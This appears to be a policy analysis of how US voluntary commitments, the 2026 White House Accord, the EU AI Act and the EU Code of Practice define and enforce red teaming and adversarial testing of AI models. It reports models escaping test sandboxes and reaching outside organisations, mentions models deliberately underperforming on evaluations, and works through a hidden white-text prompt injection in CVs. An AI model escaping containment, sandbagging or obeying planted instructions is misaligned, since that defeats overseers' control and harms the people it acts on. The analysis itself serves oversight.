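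The framework's text is not public, and its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. When Rozen reported on the tests for Reuters on August 3, a White House official gave no details about the metrics or how the government would report results. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that companies that met officials the next day agreed to the arrangement. In September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to release the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials have a decent reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. That reason doesn't extend to the names and versions of the models they tested.

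### The 2026 Accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Each company should set up four layers of control:

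1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways
2. an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure problems are fixed
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator"
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

None of the four layers mentions red teaming or any other kind of test. An auditor might well use red teaming, since trying to get past a filter is a good way to check it. But Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording that makes the auditor's task to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company plans to put 500 hacking questions to each new model and alert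 a manager if the score passes 60%. The auditor could confirm that the test ran and the alert arrived without checking whether the questions were any good.

The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. The timetable sets no date for finishing an audit, so a committee could hold that meeting before the auditor has reported anything.

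| | Is red teaming named? | Main promise | Least demanding reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | An activity, with published results | One brief exercise per major release, with a few outside experts |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | As an example | Measurement and mitigation | Other tests, with fixes for what they find |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, as good practice | A published policy on measurement and mitigation | A vague policy and a small red-team exercise |
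| Hacking tests, August 2026 | Text not public | Measurement by the government | Unknown, and companies may decline |
| Accord, September 2026 | Not in the four layers | Internal controls and an outside audit | An audit against the company's own intentions |

### Scoring the White House commitments

The best evidence on whether companies kept these promises covers the oldest set, the eight White House commitments. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied these to all 16 companies. Two of the researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

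The researchers used only information that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, so a company that tested thoroughly but published nothing about it would score zero. The average across all 30 indicators was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

For red teaming the average was 35%, from three indicators:

- **Internal red teaming.** Seven companies earned this point. They needed evidence of red teaming that covered misuse, societal risks and national security.
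- **External red teaming.** Eight companies earned this one, which was based on the promise of a detailed regime with independent experts.
- **Coverage of risks.** Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for covering all the subjects on the White House list. Google missed it because its red teaming left out tool use, and Microsoft because its testing framework left out self-replication.

The companies reported quite different activities as red teaming. Anthropic described work with outside biosecurity experts. Google had its own company-wide team and used a few independent groups for what it called unstructured red teaming. Amazon reported both manual testing by staff and automated methods. IBM recruited volunteers from its workforce.

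Cohere and Nvidia earned their external points only by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, the public competition at DEF CON in August 2023. Both companies signed the commitments that September, so they received credit for something they had already done. They had promised a regime covering all major releases, which a single competition could not provide. Cohere's Command R, whose documentation the researchers cite, came out in 2024, too late to have been tested there.

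IBM hired another company to red-team its Granite model but got no point for external red-teaming, because it had not published how the work was done. Inflection lost the point for much the same reason. To raise its score, a company would have done better to enter a public contest than to commission a serious private exercise and publish little about it.

### Activity and results

Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection all described something they called "red teaming" and scored zero for it, so using the term was not enough to earn points. The researchers wanted to know which risks the testers covered and how the company organised the work.

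They did not, however, require results for any of the three red-teaming points. Results came under a separate indicator, which followed the sixth commitment. Comparing the two gives a less flattering picture:

| | Red-teaming score | Point for publishing results of adversarial testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 100% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 67% | Yes |
| Google | 67% | No |
| Meta | 67% | No |
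| Microsoft | 33% | Yes |
| Amazon | 33% | No |
| Cohere | 33% | No |
| Scale AI | 33% | No |
| Stability AI | 33% | No |
| IBM | 0% | Yes |

Ten companies earned at least one point for red teaming, but only four of them also earned the point for publishing results. IBM published red-teaming results but scored zero for red teaming, while Google and Meta published none and scored 67%. On the red-teaming score alone, a company can therefore do better by describing its red teaming well than by reporting what it found.

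The researchers took their indicators word for word from the commitments, in which the White House had put red-teaming and its results under different headings. Their overall score counts both, but someone who quotes only the red-teaming figure might reasonably but wrongly assume that a company with 67% had published what its testers found. The point for results depends only on publication, so a company could earn it by reporting many failures and fixing none of them.

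Some of the individual scores are also debatable. The researchers gave Amazon no point for external red teaming because they found no relevant evidence, yet in their note on its published results they wrote that Amazon reported using external red teaming. They gave Anthropic the coverage point without mentioning tool use or self-replication in their note, although they denied Google the same point over tool use. In another note they credited Anthropic with evaluations of autonomous replication, but the indicator was supposed to be about red teaming.

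The best-documented shortfall is in publishing results. Amazon, Google and Meta described their adversarial testing but not its results, although in the sixth commitment they had promised to publish results for models within scope. Their remaining defence is that the models were not powerful enough to be within scope. Companies never agreed to publish evidence for the other commitments, including the first, so their silence is a much weaker reason to say they broke those commitments.

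### Answers under the Hiroshima code

In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the Hiroshima code. Nobody scores the answers. The questionnaire covers how a company tests its systems and again gives red teaming as an example. A company can answer fully by describing its methods, without disclosing how often an attack worked or which model version the testers used.

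The format has some value because readers can compare several companies' descriptions of the same subject. But it mostly collects the kind of evidence that earned Google and Meta their red-teaming points, and much less of what the two companies left out.

### The case for loose wording

Companies have a reasonable argument for general commitments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the 2026 Accord as a start that "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The more precisely a text specifies a test, the fewer companies it will suit. Adobe's main AI product in the study makes images, so a red team there should look for things like deepfakes and has no reason to check whether the image generator can copy itself. Wang and colleagues accept part of this argument. They criticise the White House for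 giving nearly identical commitments to companies with very different businesses, and they credit voluntary measures with letting companies try different approaches.

On the sceptical view, flexible terms leave companies to assess their own work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is a little unfair because there is an outside auditor, but the company still chooses the auditor and designs the controls.

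A commitment can leave the method open and still require detailed disclosure. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. For red teaming, such a report could name the version tested, who attacked it, for how long, what they found and what the company then changed. Adobe and OpenAI could both complete such a report, even if their tests were entirely different. If companies worry that details of a working attack would help criminals, they could describe the type of failure and leave out the prompt.

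## Adversarial testing in the EU AI Act

A company that breaks a voluntary promise to red-team its models risks bad publicity, but one that skips adversarial testing in the EU could also be fined. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the binding rules of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most other regulators have produced.

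Article 55 imposes the testing duty on providers, the companies that put a model on the market, but only for their "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks. A systemic risk comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU, for instance on public health or security. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

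### Standardised protocols and open-ended attacks

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the official English text. Providers must "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The purpose of the testing is to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

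The Act does not explain the terms model evaluation, adversarial testing, red teaming or adversarial training. None of them is among the 68 definitions in the original Article 3, which include "testing data" and "testing in real-world conditions". Article 55 does not mention red teaming, although INNOQ's *Obligations for Providers of GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* inserts the term in brackets under the heading "Legal Text".

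Article 55 makes adversarial testing a compulsory part of the evaluation, so a provider that measured only its model's skill at maths and coding would not comply. The word "including" therefore has a stronger effect here than in the Texas defence, where a company can choose another kind of test.

But if adversarial testing is part of the evaluation, it presumably has to follow standardised protocols too. A standardised protocol fixes the test in advance so that different people can run it and compare results. That suits a benchmark, such as the 1,000 harmful requests that the invented chatbot's developer sent to its model, but it suits red teaming much less well. The developer's ten testers found seven kinds of jailbreak because they were free to choose their own prompts.

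One way to reconcile the two is to standardise the procedure and let testers choose the attacks. A protocol could set the number of testers, their time, their access to the model and how they record failures. European banks already do something similar under TIBER-EU, a European Central Bank framework. A red team attacks a bank's live systems in set phases and with set roles, but it plans the attacks for that bank.

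Article 55 does not require this solution, however, and a fixed list of attacks is easier to standardise. If the chatbot's model is large enough for Article 55 to apply, the least demanding reading would let the developer download a well-known set of attack prompts, run them on the finished model and file the results. The article sets no minimum team size, number of hours or pass mark.

The Act does rule out the least demanding tests. Prompts that attackers abandoned two years ago would not reflect the state of the art, and prompts that try to make the chatbot swear are unrelated to systemic risk. Rerunning the seven jailbreaks on the retrained model would also be hard to justify.

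The wording allows all of this, but outsiders would have trouble finding out whether a company had done it, because the Act makes confidential the information that officials obtain under Article 55.

### Who has to run the tests

Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing. Recital 114 gives some guidance, although the Act's recitals only explain its purposes and impose no duties. The recital, as reprinted by the German data protection firm DATUREX, calls for evaluations of a model, particularly before it is first placed on the market, with adversarial testing "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

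Because of "or" and "as appropriate", a provider could do all the testing with its own staff. This wording is weaker than the White House commitments of 2023, in which companies promised both internal and external red teaming. An official could still argue that outside testers are appropriate for some risks, for example if nobody at the provider knows much about biological weapons.

Under the recital, providers should also assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously, with measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". A company that retrains its model every month would therefore have trouble relying on a single test done before the first release, although neither text sets a schedule for repeating it.

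Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and the EU's Code is much more detailed about testing than Article 55. Following a harmonised European standard would give them more protection, because the Commission would have to presume compliance on the points the standard covers. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

### One heading for tests and training

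Providers must also write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, when it asks. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain. For models with systemic risk, it adds three items:

1. a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including the results
2. where applicable, a detailed description of the measures for conducting internal or external adversarial testing "(e.g. red teaming)", and of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning"
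3. where applicable, a detailed description of how the software components fit together

The second item covers both tests of the model and changes to it. Fine-tuning is extra training on selected examples, and alignment here means getting the model to behave as its developer intends. A developer that trains its chatbot to refuse the seven jailbreaks is doing both fine-tuning and alignment.

If this developer filed ten pages about its training and half a page about the two weeks of attacks, the AI Office would learn a lot about how the model changed, but not whether the changes worked. The developer could still say that everything it wrote belonged under the heading.

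The grouping is sensible because developers attack a model, retrain it and attack it again, so a combined account could show which failures they fixed. The account would need to state which version the testers attacked and whether anyone attacked the model after the last round of training. Annex XI does not specifically require either.

Companies could also leave out the results of adversarial testing. Annex XI explicitly requires results only in its first item, on evaluation. The second item requires a description of the measures for conducting adversarial tests, which could mean the team, the tools and the timetable. A company that treats red teaming as separate from evaluation could therefore report its benchmark scores under the first item and describe only how it organised the red team under the second.

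Article 55 makes adversarial testing part of model evaluation, so the findings are evaluation results and belong under the first item. The AI Office would probably win with this argument, but it would first have to notice that the findings were missing.

### The French and German versions

The EU has 24 official languages, and every language version of the Act is equally authentic. So a French provider can rely on the French text, and a court cannot dismiss it as a translation of the English. The table compares the French text in the Official Journal (European Union, 2024) with the German text that the Council of the EU adopted the same year.

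| English | French | German |
|---|---|---|
| model evaluation (Article 55) | évaluation des modèles | Modellbewertung |
| standardised protocols (Article 55) | protocoles normalisés | standardisierte Protokolle |
| adversarial testing (Article 55 and Annex XI) | essais contradictoires | Angriffstests |
| red teaming (Annex XI) | méthode de l'équipe rouge | Red Teaming |
| evaluation strategies (Annex XI) | stratégies d'évaluation | Prüfstrategien |
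| model adaptations (Annex XI) | adaptations de modèles | Modellanpassungen |

In French law, a procedure is "contradictoire" if each side can see and answer the other's evidence, and an "expertise contradictoire" is an expert examination that both sides can attend. A French lawyer could therefore read "essais contradictoires" as tests that a company carries out in front of an opponent or inspector, who can challenge the results.

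That reading is stricter than the English text because it would require someone from outside the company, but looser because nobody would have to attack the model. A provider might claim to comply because an auditor had watched it run an ordinary benchmark.

The claim that "essais contradictoires" requires a hearing for both sides should fail. The French Annex XI allows these tests to be "internal and/or external" and gives the red-team method as an example, and a company testing its own model in private has no opposing party. When language versions differ, the EU's Court of Justice looks at the purpose of the rule and the rest of the law rather than relying on one version. The purpose of Article 55 is to find and reduce systemic risks, which has little to do with hearing both sides.

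The German term "Angriffstests" means "attack tests" and is much clearer. It is also narrower than "adversarial testing" in its broadest sense. If a tester asks a chatbot hard but innocent medical questions because earlier models got them wrong, the questions are chosen to cause failure, but a German lawyer could reasonably object that nobody has attacked anything. The German text also refers to attack tests "beim Modell" ("on the model"), so a test in which the model hacks something else would not naturally count.

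The French and German texts also differ on "standardised". The French "normalisés" is related to "norme", which the same article uses for an official European standard, so a French lawyer might expect protocols from a standards body. The German text uses "standardisiert" for the protocols but "Norm" for the official standard, which makes it easier to argue that any consistent, widely used protocol is enough. The German reading seems more workable, since Article 55 allows providers to show compliance without following a harmonised standard.

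### The duty to withstand attacks

Unlike Article 55, which requires a provider to carry out tests, Article 15(5) requires a result. High-risk AI systems, such as tools for ranking job applicants and safety components of certain products, must be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The attacks it lists include tampering with training data and feeding a model inputs designed to cause mistakes.

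Suppose a company in Munich sells a tool for ranking CVs. Its red team takes 50 weak CVs and adds an instruction to rank the applicant first, written in white text on a white background. Recruiters can't see the instruction, but the tool reads it and moves 31 of the 50 CVs into its top ten per cent.

The company has documented its test well, but the system is still easy to manipulate, so a report on the 31 CVs does not meet Article 15(5). The company could use adversarial training, showing the model thousands of CVs with hidden instructions until it learns to ignore them. It could also strip out invisible text before the model reads the CVs, which would be cheaper and probably more reliable against this trick. Either way, it then needs to test the system again with hidden instructions that it did not use in training.

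Suppose the trick then works on 2 of 50 CVs. The Act sets no threshold for whether this is good enough. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, with measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. The duty is therefore less strict than it first appears, and it has to be, because there are limits to what training can guarantee.

Article 9 still requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand. This makes it harder for a company to change the pass mark after seeing the results. But a fixed test will not reveal an attack that nobody anticipated, so the Munich company could pass its Article 9 tests and still fail to meet Article 15(5) because of white text.

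Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) observe in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that earlier research paid little attention to the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements. They identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

The word "robustness" is one source of confusion. Machine learning researchers often use it for a model's ability to withstand attacks, but Article 15 covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and uses robustness for errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a lawyer asks for evidence of robustness to find out how a hiring tool handles a badly scanned CV, an engineer might send the results of adversarial training instead.

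Article 55 has no direct equivalent of the duty to withstand attacks. It requires adequate cybersecurity for a general-purpose model and its physical infrastructure, which most obviously means protecting the model from theft and tampering. A provider must also mitigate systemic risks, so it may well have to act if a jailbreak gets the model to help with a biological weapon. But the article does not require resistance to jailbreaks in itself.

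### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, entered into force in July 2026. It left the wording of Articles 2(8), 15 and 55 and Annex XI unchanged. It amended the list of definitions in Article 3, revising "safety component" and adding two terms for smaller companies, but did not define any of the testing terms.

They postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. Article 15 will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products. The Munich company therefore has another year before it must comply.

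By then it may also have another way to show that it does. A new clause in Article 42 covers high-risk systems that fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. If such a system meets certain conditions in that law, it counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. It saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but officials will need to check that the evidence covers attacks on the model, such as the white text, as well as ordinary software flaws.

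The Omnibus also clarified how much protection a code of practice offers. Under the 2024 text, the Commission could formally approve a code and make it generally valid across the EU. Legislators removed that power, and recital 41 of the Omnibus describes the codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the EU's Code has useful evidence that it complies with Article 55, but the Commission can still find that the provider does not comply.

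The tidying was incomplete. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code of practice. Recital 41 says providers can rely on codes under Article 54(2), which is about companies' representatives in the EU. The intended reference is presumably Article 55(2).

The amendments separate tests from safety measures more clearly than Annex XI does. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The maker of a general image generator does not break the ban if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Recital 12 lists examples of safeguards, including refusal training and filters. Recital 13 covers testing. Where national law permits, it allows "red-teaming and evaluation activities" to check a system against the ban on child sexual abuse material.

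A company accused of breaking this ban could not defend itself with a red-team report alone, because the report is not a safeguard. Refusal training alone might not be enough either, because under recital 12 the measures should "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the harmful images, and the company would need a test to demonstrate that. The vocabulary is inconsistent here too. Recital 13 lists red teaming and evaluation as if they were separate, while Article 55 treats adversarial testing as part of evaluation.

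### When testing is exempt

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company puts them on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the company must still obey other EU law. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3 has a similar exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

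So the Act both requires testing and exempts it, but the two rules are mostly compatible. Suppose the chatbot's developer runs adversarial tests on its model in March and releases it in the EU in May. The Act does not regulate the March tests, but in May the developer needs a documented evaluation, for which it would naturally use the March results. The exemption does not allow it to skip the tests.

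The exemption matters more for how the developer ran the tests. If the March work fell outside the Act, the AI Office may have no power to penalise the developer for testing a dangerous model in an insecure environment.

This problem arose in practice in the summer of 2026. In *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, Faisal (2026) reports that during cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's models broke out of test environments that should have kept them off the internet. The models then got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, an Anthropic model also gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations.

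OpenAI's tests measured hacking ability, with the model as the attacker. They were model evaluations, but probably not adversarial testing of the model as Article 55 uses the term. The difference does not affect the exemption, which covers every kind of testing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act's text supports both sides.

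If the models were not yet on the market, the companies have a strong argument. A cybersecurity evaluation is testing in any ordinary sense of the word, and an unreleased model in development may not meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The exception for testing in real-world conditions helps the Commission less than its wording suggests. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and the companies had intended to keep their agents inside such an environment.

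The Commission can point to another part of Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release or use. The mention of development would seem to add little if everything before release were exempt. The companies could answer that mistakes in development often cause harm only after release, for example if someone plants a backdoor in the training data and later uses it.

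The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it is a much weaker defence for a model that was already on sale in the EU. The dispute could therefore depend on which version of each model the companies were testing and whether they had already released it.

Article 2(8) was meant to let researchers work without filing paperwork for every experiment. It is less suited to the most powerful models, which evaluators sometimes test with their safeguards removed. Other laws can still make it a crime to hack another company's computers, but they mostly apply after the damage is done and do not set standards for a test environment.

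### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An implementing regulation that entered into force on August 10, 2026 sets out the details of the procedure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings.

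These powers make it riskier for a provider to rely on the least demanding reading of Article 55. If a company runs only a stock list of prompts, the Commission's experts might find a serious jailbreak within a day. Even a thorough red team can miss things, so this would not by itself prove that the company breached its testing duty. But the Commission could compare the company's records with its own experts' work and ask why the company had not tried the same.

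The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties until the company complies. Article 55 can therefore apply to the model behind a chatbot while the new powers apply to the chatbot itself.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October on the first attempt to use the rules for models. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, listed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" among the subjects.

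The Act is vaguest on external evaluation, the subject closest to adversarial testing. Under Recital 114, a provider decides whether outside testing is appropriate. The AI Office can ask a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic why it did or did not use outside testers, but it would have to explain why not using them was a breach.

As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was "currently assessing" their replies. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that proceedings could open in December but the decision might be delayed until January.

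If the Commission proceeds, the dates could cause a further dispute. OpenAI's models escaped in July, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that a fine would be retroactive. The Commission could reply that the company already had the duties in July, and that any failure to assess or reduce the risks after August 2 would be a separate matter.

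## Model evaluation and red-teaming in the EU Code of Practice

Most leading American and European AI developers have chosen to show compliance with Article 55 by following the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote its chapter on severe risks, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. The chapter sets out ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and puts most of the detail on testing in an appendix.

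Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined, citing concerns that the Code could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not immunity, because following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" under its statement of objectives. This could matter for adversarial testing, which Article 55 makes compulsory and the Code treats differently.

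### Red teaming as an example

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each systemic risk that a signatory has identified. One of its examples of a suitable method is "red-teaming and other methods of adversarial testing". The others are:

- benchmarks, sets of questions with known answers, and tests in which the model carries out a task
- simulations
- uplift studies, which compare people working with the model to people working without it
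- proxy evaluations, which replace tasks involving classified material with safer ones
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it

The measure joins its examples with "and/or", so if this were the only relevant sentence, a company could choose benchmarks and an uplift study and leave out adversarial testing.

The Code's glossary defines model evaluation broadly, as "a systemic risk assessment technique" that companies can use at any stage of the assessment. A literature review would fit that definition, although Measure 3.1 deals with literature reviews separately, as information that does not depend on a particular model. The glossary has no entries for red teaming, adversarial testing or benchmarks.

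The Code's drafters chose the term "risk modelling" over the more common "threat modelling" because, according to the glossary, "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. "Red teaming" also has a specific meaning in that field, but the drafters kept the term without defining it.

The most useful entry for a lawyer is the one for "including", which makes whatever follows that word or its grammatical variations a minimum requirement. Examples are not part of that minimum. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations to "include open-ended testing of the model", so open-ended testing is compulsory, while red teaming is only an example. A company that ran only fixed benchmarks would break the measure, but one whose staff explored the model without hostile intent would probably satisfy it, since the purpose is to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of what the model can do.

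The Code, unlike the Act, is official only in English, so translation adds no further difficulty. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* notes that English is the only official version above its machine translations.

### Attacking the model or the company

Red teaming appears again in Appendix 4.5, with a different meaning. To protect their models from theft, signatories should use "frequent red-teaming" to check network and physical access and find gaps in security, which can be done without prompting the model. For example, one member of the team might phone the IT help desk, pretend to be an engineer who has lost a password, and try to copy the model's weights. Another might try to walk into the data centre behind a delivery driver.

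This is the older, security meaning of red teaming, and a company can be good at one kind and bad at the other. A model that is well protected against theft may still explain how to make a nerve agent if a user writes the request in Morse code.

The word "frequent" applies only to the security exercise, because Measure 3.2 sets no frequency for attacks on the model. *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, by HackerOne, a company that sells red teaming, lists "frequent red teaming" as a requirement and describes it as uncovering weaknesses in models. An AI developer could make the opposite mistake and present its quarterly break-in tests as evidence that it had red-teamed its model.

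The security exercise is not strictly compulsory either. A signatory may replace it with another measure that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice in its Model Report, the document it files with the AI Office. None of the security commitment applies to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

### What a test has to achieve

The Code makes up for much of its loose vocabulary by setting standards for the tests themselves. Most of these standards are in Appendix 3, which governs the full risk assessment signatories must complete before putting a model on the market. CSET called the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

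Under Appendix 3.1, evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate under the test conditions. A company can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs and test data kept out of training. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.

A red-teaming search is hard to reproduce. If the invented chatbot's ten testers started again from nothing, they would not find the same seven jailbreaks. They could, however, make their findings reproducible by saving each conversation so that another team could replay it and see whether the jailbreak works.

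Appendix 3.2, on capability elicitation, requires evaluators to bring out the model's abilities at least as well as potential misusers could, and to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluators might give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. A company that feared misuse by skilled hackers could not give the model only one attempt at each hacking task and report the low score.

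Appendix 3.3 covers attacks on safeguards. It requires evaluations to assess how well safety mitigations work, "including under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further to remove its refusals. Under the glossary's rule about "including", adversarial pressure is part of the minimum. But how broad and deep the evaluations must be depends on how far the company relies on its safeguards when it decides that a risk is acceptable. The Code's main duty to carry out adversarial testing is therefore conditional, unlike the one in Article 55.

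Appendix 3.4 makes a token effort, such as an afternoon spent rerunning seven jailbreaks, hard to defend. It suggests qualifications for the evaluators, such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field, and requires adequate access, staff and computing power. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

Signatories must also use independent external evaluators, with some exceptions. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this as an answer to worries about companies "grading their own homework". The requirement is much stricter than Recital 114 of the Act, which lets a provider choose between internal and external testing. But it doesn't require the external evaluators to do any red-teaming. They could run an uplift study and leave all attacks on the safeguards to the company's own staff.

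The Code gives outside evaluators more freedom after a model is released. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the evaluators follow basic rules, the signatory may not retaliate against them and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This measure suits open-ended red teaming better than any other part of the Code because the signatory doesn't choose the attacks.

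### Five random samples

Under Annex XI of the Act, a company could describe how it organised its red team and omit what the team found. The Code mostly prevents this. Red teaming is a method of model evaluation under Measure 3.2, so its findings come under Measure 7.3, which requires the Model Report to include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". The report must also explain how the company ran and scored each evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities.

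For each relevant evaluation, the company must add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents it from showing only its five most reassuring conversations. Five is a small number for a red-team exercise, however. The invented chatbot's testers sent 4,000 messages, of which 300 (7.5%) drew a harmful answer. If the company counts each message and its answer as one sample, the chance that five random samples contain no harmful answer is

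0.925^5 ≈ 0.68

So about two times in three, officials would see only harmless exchanges in their five samples, even though the test found seven working jailbreaks. Officials would need 39 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

Officials can therefore learn more from the samples about how a test was done than about what it found. An official who reads five exchanges can tell whether the testers wrote inventive attacks or pasted old prompts from the internet. For the findings, officials depend on the duty to report all results and to include any exchange that materially affects the understanding of a risk. They can also request more samples.

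### Ways to test less

While a model is in development, Measure 1.2 allows "lighter-touch" evaluations that do not have to meet Appendix 3. The company runs them at trigger points it chooses, such as each doubling of the computing power used in training, and an automated benchmark is enough. This is sensible because companies could not assemble a team of biologists every fortnight, and they must still complete the full assessment before release.

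The full assessment need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate". A company that updates its chatbot every month could argue that its red teaming from March still covers the model in June. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that seriously undermines its earlier reasons for calling the risk acceptable, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. Further training can be such a change if it materially alters what the model can do or tends to do. The company first judges whether a change meets this test, and the AI Office may see that judgement only later.

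The more generous exemption is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A reference model has usually been through the full assessment, but a model that was on the market before July 10, 2025 can also qualify, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. To use the exemption for a particular risk, the company must show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm
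- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases
- no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk much

The company then does not need external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the exemption covers every risk, the company also does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report.

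Suppose a developer makes a smaller, cheaper version of its flagship model. The smaller model contains less biological knowledge, so it scores lower on the biology benchmarks. It is also worse at recognising disguised harmful requests, and a simple role-play gets past its refusals. The biology scores would not show this weakness. The third condition would catch it only if the developer knew about the difference, which gives the developer a reason not to look very hard.

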